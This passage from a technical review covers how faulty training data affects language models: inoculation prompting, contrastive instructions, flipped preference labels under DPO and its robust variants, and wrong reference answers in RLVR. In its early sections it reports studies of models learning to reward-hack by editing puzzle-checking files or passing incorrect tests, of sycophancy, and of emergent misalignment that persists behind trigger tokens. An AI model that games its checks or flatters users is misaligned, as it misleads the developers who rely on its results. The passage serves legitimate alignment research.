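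In experiments with deliberately wrong trivia answers, two changes to the training data made models give fewer misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt was repeated at test time. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when the training data included reasoning traces, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed them from the same data.

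Later papers try to make the unwanted habit harder to trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that show the habit and gives the clean examples a variety of other prompts, including negated versions of the instruction. This should teach the model that similar wording can call for normal behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token, which the developer removes before release so that users can't type it. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and harassment. They conclude from the model's internal activity that the harmful behaviour is still present but that ordinary inputs can't trigger it.

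A new token doesn't necessarily prevent accidental triggers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), English synonyms for the token often still produced misaligned behaviour, as did prompts that negated the inoculation prompt.

Wichers and colleagues state other limits. A developer can ask only for unwanted behaviour they know about before training. Inoculation made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave on request, and one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more often with other harmful requests. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The researchers tested only SFT.

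### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In SFT, the added instruction changes the context of a response that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its responses after reading the instruction, so asking it to cheat can also make it do so sooner and more often.

Inoculation can still prevent cheating from turning into broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic used it to reduce emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude.

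In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Some training prompts described cheating as acceptable. Models trained with these prompts still learned to cheat, but on other evaluations they were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Each condition had five training runs. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit with the models they tested.

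They also tried to deliver the same message before reinforcement learning, through about 56,000 machine-written documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had seen neither the documents nor the inoculation prompt, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. Teaching the model through documents that cheating is acceptable evidently did not have the same effect as saying so in the prompt, at least for this model and at this scale.

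Inoculation can also reduce useful learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by editing the files that defined and checked the puzzle. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 responses, of which 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of test puzzles. Inoculation during reinforcement learning greatly reduced cheating, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheating responses before fine-tuning worked better, as cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, the highest share of any method tested. When a developer can easily identify the bad responses, removing them looks safer than changing their prompts.

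### Finding an instruction that a failed response satisfies

Inoculation rewrites the prompt to ask for the bad habit in the response, so that the model won't adopt the habit in general. Hindsight relabelling also rewrites the prompt to fit the response, but it does so to teach the model to follow instructions. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. A developer could discard the answer or replace it with "Canberra". Hindsight relabelling instead keeps the answer and changes the prompt to "What is Australia's largest city?", which makes the pair a correct training example.

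*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) applied this idea to language models. The method trains on both successful and failed responses, and it outperformed the baselines on tasks from BigBench, a collection of language tests. The new instruction has to match the response. If the model had answered "Melbourne", pairing that answer with the question about the largest city would also be wrong.

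Hindsight relabelling succeeds if the model learns to give the response whenever it sees the new instruction. With inoculation, the same link between prompt and response is a drawback, because the prompt can bring the bad behaviour back.

### One text with a true and a false instruction

A prompt that doesn't fit its response can be useful if training marks it as wrong. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) used such prompts to teach a model to write long texts that meet many requirements. Preference labels were impractical because people struggle to compare two texts of several thousand words, so *Suri* paired each human-written text with two instructions. The true instruction listed about ten requirements that the text met. GPT-4-turbo made the false one by slightly editing each requirement so that the text no longer met it.

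Their training loss adds a second term to the SFT loss. For a text y, a true instruction x₊ and a corrupted instruction x₋, this term is

− log σ( log [odds(y | x₊) / odds(y | x₋)] )

where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of the text given the instruction. If the text is equally likely under both instructions, the term is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the odds are nine times higher under the true instruction, it falls to 0.11. The model can't reduce this term by making the text more likely under both instructions equally. It has to respond to the details that differ.

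Pham and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with this loss and compared it with a version trained by SFT on the true instructions alone. Both models satisfied most requirements, but human judges generally preferred the one trained with the contrastive loss because it incorporated the requirements more coherently and informatively. If corrupted instructions were mistaken for true ones and used in ordinary SFT, they would teach the model to ignore the details that the contrast was meant to teach it to follow.

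### When a small change in wording matters

Changing one word of a prompt can greatly weaken inoculation, even though scrambling every word of the instructions did little harm to Llama-8B. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which it praised users for correct answers to arithmetic problems. Because the users were always right, the model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked far less well. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that calling the assistant "malicious" prevented emergent misalignment better than calling it "evil".

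The contrast arises partly because scrambling a request usually leaves the task unchanged, while a short edit, such as adding "insecure" to a coding request, can change what counts as a good answer.

However, "Behave" and "Respond" mean almost the same thing to a person here, so a developer can't always judge the effect of an edit by reading it. Tan and colleagues found a stranger case with a model that had learned to like owls from training data made of numbers. A prompt about hating owls blocked the preference as effectively as one about loving them, while a prompt about loving birds did not block it. Mentioning owls seemed to matter more than what the prompt said about them.

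A developer can test an edit to the prompt before training by measuring how probable the unwanted response is under each version. This takes little compute, but it is an imperfect guide to whether the edit will work. Three of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried on Gemma brought out a lot of sycophancy before training but gave little protection against it.

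## Flipped preference labels in DPO and reward models

If fewer than half of the preference labels flip at random, Canberra still wins most comparisons with Sydney, but by a smaller majority, which takes more labels to detect.

### How many extra labels random flips cost

In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers response 1 with probability p = σ(r₁ − r₂). Suppose each label then flips with probability e, regardless of the prompt and the responses. The recorded label favours response 1 if the judge preferred it and the label didn't flip, or if the judge preferred response 2 and the label did:

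p̃ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random flips therefore multiply response 1's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. With n labels on a close comparison, the share that favours response 1 typically differs from its true value by about 1/(2√n) through chance. To keep the smaller lead as easy to distinguish from chance, this variation has to shrink by the same factor, which takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

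| Flip rate | Lead that remains | Labels needed for each clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The formula assumes that the comparison is close and that flips are random, independent, and equally common on every pair. On clear comparisons, flips multiply the number of labels needed by a larger factor, but the number stays small. If judges prefer Canberra 90% of the time, its lead reaches twice the chance variation after about 2 clean labels, or 13 labels with 20% flips. If they prefer one of two essays 60% of the time, reaching the same threshold takes 96 clean labels, or 274 with 20% flips. Few datasets have that many labels on one pair, so a model has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

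More labels don't fully correct for flipped ones. If clean labels favour Canberra over Sydney 95% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores Canberra 2.9 points higher. If 20% of the labels are flipped, they favour Canberra 77% of the time and the gap falls to 1.2. At a flip rate of e, the gap can't exceed ln((1 − e)/e), which is 1.4 when e is 20% and 0.4 when it is 40%. The better response still ranks first, but reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so smaller gaps change the model less.

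### How often judges disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from earlier papers. Crowd workers who compared answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, had error rates of 19% to 37%. AI judges had rates of 15% to 34% on the same test and 22% on summaries of Reddit posts. Reward models ranged from 21% to 37% across several datasets.

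These rates count disagreements with some reference judgement, and a disagreement isn't always a mistake. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that annotators agreed about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogues from Anthropic. If two annotators err independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 63% when e is about 25%. But some of the disagreement must come from real differences in taste, which would remain even if the annotators were more careful.

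Many experiments add flips to HH-RLHF, which already contains wrong labels, so their true noise rates are higher than the stated ones. If 25% of the labels are wrong at the start, flipping a random 40% of all labels raises the total noise rate to 45%. This shrinks the lead of correct labels over wrong ones from 50 percentage points to 10.

### From clean labels to coin flips

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating a reward model's scores as correct. They trained this model, which had 11 billion parameters, on human preferences. A smaller model, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, corrupted some of the labels, and trained T5-Large on the pairs with DPO. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. The win rate was the share of test prompts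 on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but at 50% noise the trained model was worse than the starting model.

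The formula for extra labels predicts this shape. With a dataset of fixed size, raising the noise from 20% to 30% is like losing a little over half of the labels, and raising it from 40% to 45% is like losing three quarters.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. They flipped labels at random, made errors more likely when the two responses' scores were close, or added a random number to each score before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, so the researchers concluded that the type of noise doesn't matter, only the rate. But none of these errors consistently favoured one kind of response, such as longer or more flattering ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges whose errors do.

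The type of noise did affect how well filtering worked. Keeping only the pairs with a clear gap between the two scores helped with the second and third kinds of noise, whose errors fall mostly on close pairs, even when it discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. The filter measured the gaps with the reward model that defined the correct labels, and a developer has no such model. Increasing DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model did not generally help, and a higher dropout rate made results worse.

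Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of the labels. They measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the response that people preferred. Accuracy fell from 63.63% with no added flips to 61.28% with 20% of labels flipped, 58.54% with 30% and 55.23% with 40%.

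The test labels have errors too, so the measured fall of 8.4 points may understate the real loss. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model would score only 75%, and every real difference in accuracy would appear half as large. The real loss would then be about 17 points.

### Why DPO learns from wrong labels

DPO works with a margin m, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the response labelled as preferred (y₁) and away from the rejected one (y₂):

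m = β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(m), and each pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to a weight, σ(−m). At the start m is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. As the model learns to prefer correct capitals to wrong ones, flipped pairs gain weight and correctly labelled pairs lose it. A correctly labelled pair with m = 3 has a weight of 0.05, while a flipped pair with m = −3 has a weight of 0.95.

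A pair also tends to have only one label, so no second label contradicts it. The model can keep lowering the loss on that pair by widening the margin, even if the label is wrong.

A related method, IPO, replaces the DPO loss with (m − ½)², which penalises margins that are too wide as well as too narrow. If a share e of the labels on similar pairs conflict with the rest, the best margin is ½(1 − 2e). With 40% of labels flipped, the best margin falls from 0.5 to 0.1 but still has the correct sign.

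### Subtracting the expected errors

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss itself. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair in the order given by its label, and L′ the loss with the order reversed. Their method, rDPO, minimises

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose ten labels compare Canberra with Sydney and two are flipped. With e = 0.2, the formula becomes 1.33L − 0.33L′. Let C be the loss on a label that favours Canberra and S the loss on one that favours Sydney. The eight correct labels contribute 8(1.33C − 0.33S), and the two flipped ones contribute 2(1.33S − 0.33C). The S terms cancel, and the total is 10C, which is what ten correct labels would have given. With real data, the cancellation holds only on average.

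The formula needs the flip rate e, which can't be determined from noisy labels alone. If 80% of labels favour one essay over another, all the judges may prefer that essay and one label in five may have flipped, or no labels may have flipped and one judge in five may prefer the other essay. A developer can estimate e by checking a sample of labels or, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did, try several values and see which works best on held-out data.

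They also prove that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, the factor derived above. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, a simplified model, and a starting model that produces varied enough responses. It shows that this many labels are enough, but fewer may also work.

Their main test trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped labels, while rDPO reached 0.99 with flipped labels. The test was unusually favourable because they knew the flip rate and had removed pairs whose rewards were close.

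On HH-RLHF, where the noise rate was unknown, the benefit was smaller. With Llama-2-7B, DPO raised the win rate by 45.8% over the starting model, and rDPO raised it by 51.2%. The best results came with e = 0.1, far below the 25% that annotator agreement suggests. One explanation is that much of the disagreement reflects differences in taste, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for.

The correction has a drawback when each pair appears only once. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to the weight that DPO gives each pair, where e is the assumed flip rate. At a rate of 40%, this adds 2 to a weight that never exceeds 1 in DPO. The added weight pushes the model in the right direction on average, but it also applies to flipped pairs and stays constant throughout training. A model that can memorise individual pairs could therefore go further wrong with rDPO than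 with DPO.

### Why label smoothing gives mixed results

Label smoothing is an older remedy. Its DPO version, cDPO, minimises (1 − e)L + eL′. The only important difference from rDPO is that cDPO adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which nearly reverses the effect. For the ten labels on Canberra and Sydney, the total loss is 6.8C + 3.2S, as if 32% of the labels had flipped instead of 20%. Smoothing keeps the model from becoming too confident in any label, because very wide margins now raise the loss, but it doesn't remove the errors.

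Smoothing should help when the main problem is that DPO widens its margins too far, and do little when its margins are already too small. The results vary accordingly. In the film-review test, smoothing lowered the average reward from 0.88 to 0.83. Galatolo and Beloucif found a large benefit when they trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 50,000 noisy labels. In comparisons with a model trained on the original labels, it lost 63% of the time without smoothing and 33% with strong smoothing. Most of the improvement came from ties, which rose from 20% to 43%, while wins rose from 17% to 25%.

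### Discounting labels that the model disputes

Another approach uses the model's own predictions to judge which labels are suspect. Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, weights each pair in proportion to σ(m)^(1/β′), where β′ is an adjustable constant. At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the label. Multiplying this by DPO's own weight gives σ(m)σ(−m), which is largest at m = 0 and small when the model assigns the label a probability near 0 or 1. The flipped pair with m = −3 now gets the same weight as a correct pair with m = 3.

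Dr. DPO gives less weight to examples the model handles badly. Its name comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually gives such examples more weight to prepare a model for the worst case. Dr. DPO's practical advantage is that it needs no estimate of the flip rate, although β′ may need tuning.

In Wu and colleagues' test with 40% added flips, preference accuracy was 55.2% for DPO, 57.1% for rDPO and 58.8% for Dr. DPO. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred responses, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40%. It's hard to see why flipping labels would improve a model, so this measure may be too erratic for ranking the methods. Accuracy and answer quality can also diverge for other reasons. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the version of DPO that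 best predicted AI judges' preferences did not write the best answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose UDPO, whose loss is

−log [(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e)

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − e gives (1 − e)σ(m) + eσ(−m), the probability of the recorded label after accounting for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same loss, apart from a constant, and set it aside because its average under flips differs from the clean loss. This objection isn't decisive, because minimising the loss still recovers the right preferences given enough labels and the right value of e. Like Dr. DPO, the loss gives almost no weight to labels to which the model assigns very low probability.

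Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still reaches the right solution if the developer overestimates e, the share of flipped labels, but they assume that one response in every pair is certainly better and that all disagreement is noise. A high setting is therefore safe for questions with one right answer, such as the name of a capital city, but risky for matters of taste. Suppose 70% of people honestly prefer one essay and the developer sets e to 0.4. The loss then treats the other 30% as mistakes and pushes the model towards the majority's choice without limit.

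They compared the methods on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries (TL;DR). Llama-3.2-3B gave these win rates against its starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 69.3 |
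| rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 |

DPO lost about 16 points on each dataset when 40% of the labels were flipped, while rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO lost much less. On TL;DR, DPO was already about 14 points behind with no added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to errors in the original labels. Yet IPO, which doesn't correct for label errors, eliminated the gap on TL;DR, so DPO's tendency to widen margins may contribute more to it than label errors do. No method was best throughout, and the papers that introduce rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO each report that their own method does best overall.

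### Finding flipped labels and reversing them

*PerpCorrect* repairs the data instead of changing the loss. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, start from perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a helper model with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be right.
2. For every pair in the noisy dataset, subtract the log perplexity of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. A high value means that the helper finds the "preferred" response less likely, so the label may have flipped.
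3. Add the most clearly correct pairs to the helper's training data, along with the most clearly flipped ones after reversing their labels. Train it again and repeat.
4. Fit two bell curves to the final values, one for correct pairs and one for flipped pairs, and reverse the labels on the flipped side of the point where the curves cross.

Before the first step, the values for correct and flipped pairs were indistinguishable, so the method depends on the few clean pairs. With Llama-2-7B, it gave higher accuracy than DPO, cDPO and rDPO at flip rates from 10% to 40%. Unlike the filter Gao and colleagues tried, it can detect random flips because it checks which response is labelled as preferred, not just whether the pair is close.

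Imperfect repair still helps. Reducing the flip rate from 20% to 10% lowers the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label from 2.8 to 1.6. But the helper model might flip correct labels from people whose preferences differ from those it was trained on. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained model's internal representations, preferred and rejected responses formed distinguishable groups, but the separation was much weaker or absent in versions already trained on standard preferences. A helper built from such a version might treat an unfamiliar preference as a labelling error.

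### What 50,000 poor labels are worth

Most of these experiments flip labels artificially, but Galatolo and Beloucif studied errors from a real labelling system. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. The probe then labelled 50,000 more pairs, and its labels matched the original ones only 57% to 62% of the time. They used DPO to train five models on the probe's labels and compared them with models trained on fewer original labels.

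If the probe's errors were random, its 50,000 labels would be equivalent under the formula to 50,000 × (1 − 2e)² original ones, or about 1,000 at 57% accuracy and 2,900 at 62%. The measured break-even point was between 1,000 and 2,500. That is a close match for such a rough formula, but it may be partly luck, since a probe's errors depend on the text and aren't random. The result also shows why a developer might accept very poor labels, because the probe needed only 500 human labels and its output was as useful as at least twice that many.

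Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates the noise best. On HH-RLHF, IPO models trained on probe labels won or tied 55% to 94% of comparisons with models trained on all 50,000 original labels, compared with 33% to 39% for DPO. But on two other datasets, most IPO models trained on probe labels lost to IPO models trained on random labels. The probe was right about 75% of the time on one of those datasets, so its labels contained useful information. IPO may have seemed tolerant partly because it made little use of the labels.

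### Clear preferences survive more flips

The same flip rate can be harmless on one subject and serious on another. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this for DPO, IPO and similar methods. They represent each example as a point inside the model, and opposite preferences form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays near zero until the flip rate is close to 50%, and having more labels keeps it near zero at even higher flip rates. If the clusters overlap, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. In both cases, accuracy falls almost linearly to 50% as the flip rate approaches 50%.

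Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour. The model's internal representations separated the two sides well for statements on "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals with agents one can't communicate with), and poorly for statements on "desire to remove safety precautions". The model kept its accuracy up to higher flip rates on the well-separated topic. An instruction-tuned version separated the two sides better on both topics and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less well and was less robust.

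A developer can measure this separation before training. Important preferences may not be the clear ones, and in this case the safety topic was the more fragile.

### How label errors reach the model through a reward model

In the film-review test, the reward model in RLHF gave only weak protection against random flips, though in principle it can average them out because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained with 40% of labels flipped reached an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.99 for clean labels and 0.88 for DPO on the same flipped labels. Smoothing the reward model's labels raised the result to 0.87, and the rDPO correction raised it to 0.94.

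Wang and colleagues tested reward models more directly. The starting model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a judge compared that pick with the starting model's default response. For Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF, the pick won 80.0% of the time with no added flips and 69.7% with 40% of labels flipped. For the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, so the default response was the better choice overall. Training the reward model with a version of the UDPO loss raised that 43.9% to 58.2%.

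The 43.9% might mean only that the default response was better than a typical sample, because a reward model that had learned nothing would pick at random. It might also mean that the reward model had learned something false. Flips enter the data at random, but a reward model that partly memorises them may score a certain phrase too highly, and it will then do so every time. That makes the noise systematic by the definition that Egashira and colleagues use for rewards, and reinforcement learning can train the policy to repeat the phrase.

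A bias that annotators share is worse than random flips, because the reward model learns it even from unlimited data. Suppose the quality of an answer is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, so the best answer has 200 words and a quality of 4. If annotators also add 2 points per hundred words, the labels fit a reward of 6L − L². Reinforcement learning will then push answers towards 300 words, where the reward is 9 but the quality is only 3. Random flips would have shrunk the differences between scores but left the peak at 200 words. Researchers call it overoptimisation when training keeps raising a model's score from the reward model while the true quality of its answers falls.

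Random and systematic errors can produce the same noise rate. Two datasets can each have 20% of their labels wrong. In one, the errors are random, so every kind of comparison still has a correct majority of 80%. In the other, annotators are wrong whenever the better answer is the shorter one, which happens in a fifth of the pairs, and collecting more labels on those pairs repeats the error. A majority vote of three annotators would cut independent random errors from 20% to about 10%, but it wouldn't reduce a bias that all three share.

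The corrected losses don't solve this either. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, but the rate must stay below 50% on every pair. Annotators who usually choose the longer of two answers will violate that condition on the pairs where the shorter one is better. Dr. DPO and PerpCorrect use a model's scores to spot bad labels, and a model that has learned the bias will score the biased labels as correct.

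### Faults in the preferred and the rejected response

A correctly labeled pair can still contain a bad response. Experiments that flip labels can't show whether faults in the preferred response matter more than faults in the rejected one, because each flip misplaces both. DPO's update applies the same weight to the gradient that raises the preferred response's log probability and the gradient that lowers the rejected one's.

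Flaws in the preferred and rejected responses needn't do equal harm, even if the two responses have equal weight. A poor preferred response can teach the model a fault. If the preferred response is "Canberra, obviously, look it up" and the rejected one is "Sydney", the label is right but the model also learns to be rude. A very poor rejected response mostly wastes the pair. If the preferred response is a polite "Canberra" and the rejected one is a string of random letters, the model learns very little, because it would hardly ever have written those letters. Wasted pairs still leave the model with less to learn from, which may be one reason why Yu and colleagues gained so much from a filter that took the quality of the rejected response into account.

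Before DPO, many developers fine-tune the model on the preferred responses alone, as Gao and colleagues did for their dialogue task. Each flipped label then gives the model the worse response to imitate during fine-tuning, as well as the wrong preference during DPO.

Wu and colleagues isolated this effect by adding rejected responses from HH-RLHF to the SFT data while leaving the DPO data unchanged. The more they added, the lower the best value of β became. With film reviews, a β of 0.01 gave better results than 0.1 when all the SFT data was poor. A low β lets DPO move further from a bad starting model. Lowering β did not make up for flipped labels in the DPO data itself, where moving further also means following the wrong labels further.

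## Reinforcement learning against wrong reference answers

In RLVR, a wrong reference answer is a fault on the target side, but it affects the model only through the rewards. The damage therefore depends on which answers the model gives.

### From a reference answer to an update

Most RLVR experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It takes the rewards for the responses to one question, often 8 or 16 of them, and works out an advantage for each response i:

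Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the response's reward, m is the mean reward of the responses to that question, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital eight times, with "Canberra" five times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once.

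| Reference answer | Advantage of each "Canberra" | Advantage of each "Sydney" | Advantage of "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Sydney | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Perth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra, but with every reward flipped | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

If the reference answer is wrongly "Sydney", training pushes the model towards Sydney and away from Canberra. If it is "Perth", which the model never answers, all eight rewards are 0 and the question has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong reference answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't.

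### The case that wrong rewards hardly matter

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
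| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model answered each training problem many times. Training used only the problems where its most common answer was marked wrong, with that answer as the reference. This produced over four fifths of the gain from training on correct answers. Rewards set by coin toss, which contained no information about the problems, produced nearly three quarters of that gain.

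Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, picked questions at random and reversed the rewards for every response to them, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 75.85% on MATH-500 without noise and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped.

Averaging explains both results. As with flipped preference labels, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which leaves a fifth of it when 40% of rewards are flipped and nothing at 50%. Lv and colleagues instead attribute the tolerance to useful reasoning in wrong responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same flips also penalise useful reasoning in right responses.

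Lv and colleagues report that the model rose from 5% to 72%, but much of that rise must have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, because Shao and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 41.6% with a different prompt. The training run was also short. The published curves cover 150 steps of 128 questions, or 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000, so the model had little chance to see a flipped question twice and memorise it.

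Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) lists it as collapsing at a 30% flip rate.

### Rechecking the wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

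The researchers then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared these with the supposedly wrong answer, and GPT-5 judged the cases the program might have missed. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised the judge's instructions until they found no errors in a sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the original data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between 16.4% and the eight out of 20 in the first sample, so it is safer to treat 16.4% as a minimum.

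Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on these problems and compared it with the same model trained on clean data. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition sets AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and did up to 5.6 points worse on some tests. This suggests that any gains from the wrong answers came from practising the format.

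When they mixed wrong and correct answers, the average loss rose steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. They conclude that no level of noise is safe. The steady rise is better evidence for this than the loss at 10%, which is too small to prove it alone. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth over three points on a single year's test.

Random answers did the most damage. When the reference answers were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, even though the researchers stopped the run early.

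The correct answers hidden in the earlier data probably explain only part of the disagreement. Models trained on wrong answers scored lower on MATH-500 than models trained on correct ones, by 5.0 points in the original experiment and 9.0 in the new one. If the accuracy loss grows in proportion to the noise rate, making 16% of the answers correct would reduce it by only about 1.6 points. Training length may explain some of the rest. Shao and colleagues reported accuracy after 300 steps, whereas Zhu and Kang trained for about 600. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average accuracy of the model trained on wrong answers peaked near step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

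Their reply also leaves part of the robustness claim unrefuted. Hidden correct answers can't explain the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, because a coin toss has no reference answer to recheck. They also did not repeat the flipping experiment. They object that real verifiers follow fixed rules and don't flip rewards at random. That is a good reason not to apply the 40% figure to wrong reference answers, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong for random flips.

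### Five algorithms that did not help

Several newer algorithms are supposed to make RLVR more stable or more tolerant of noise. Zhu and Kang tested five of them with half of the reference answers wrong:

- Dr. GRPO removes biases that come from GRPO's averaging, including the division by s.
- TIS corrects for small differences between the copy of the model that writes responses and the copy in training.
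- DAPO skips questions on which every response earns the same reward, and gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely.
- SAPO adjusts how far a single update can move the model.
- PGFC corrects the update for a known noise rate. The researchers gave it the true rate.

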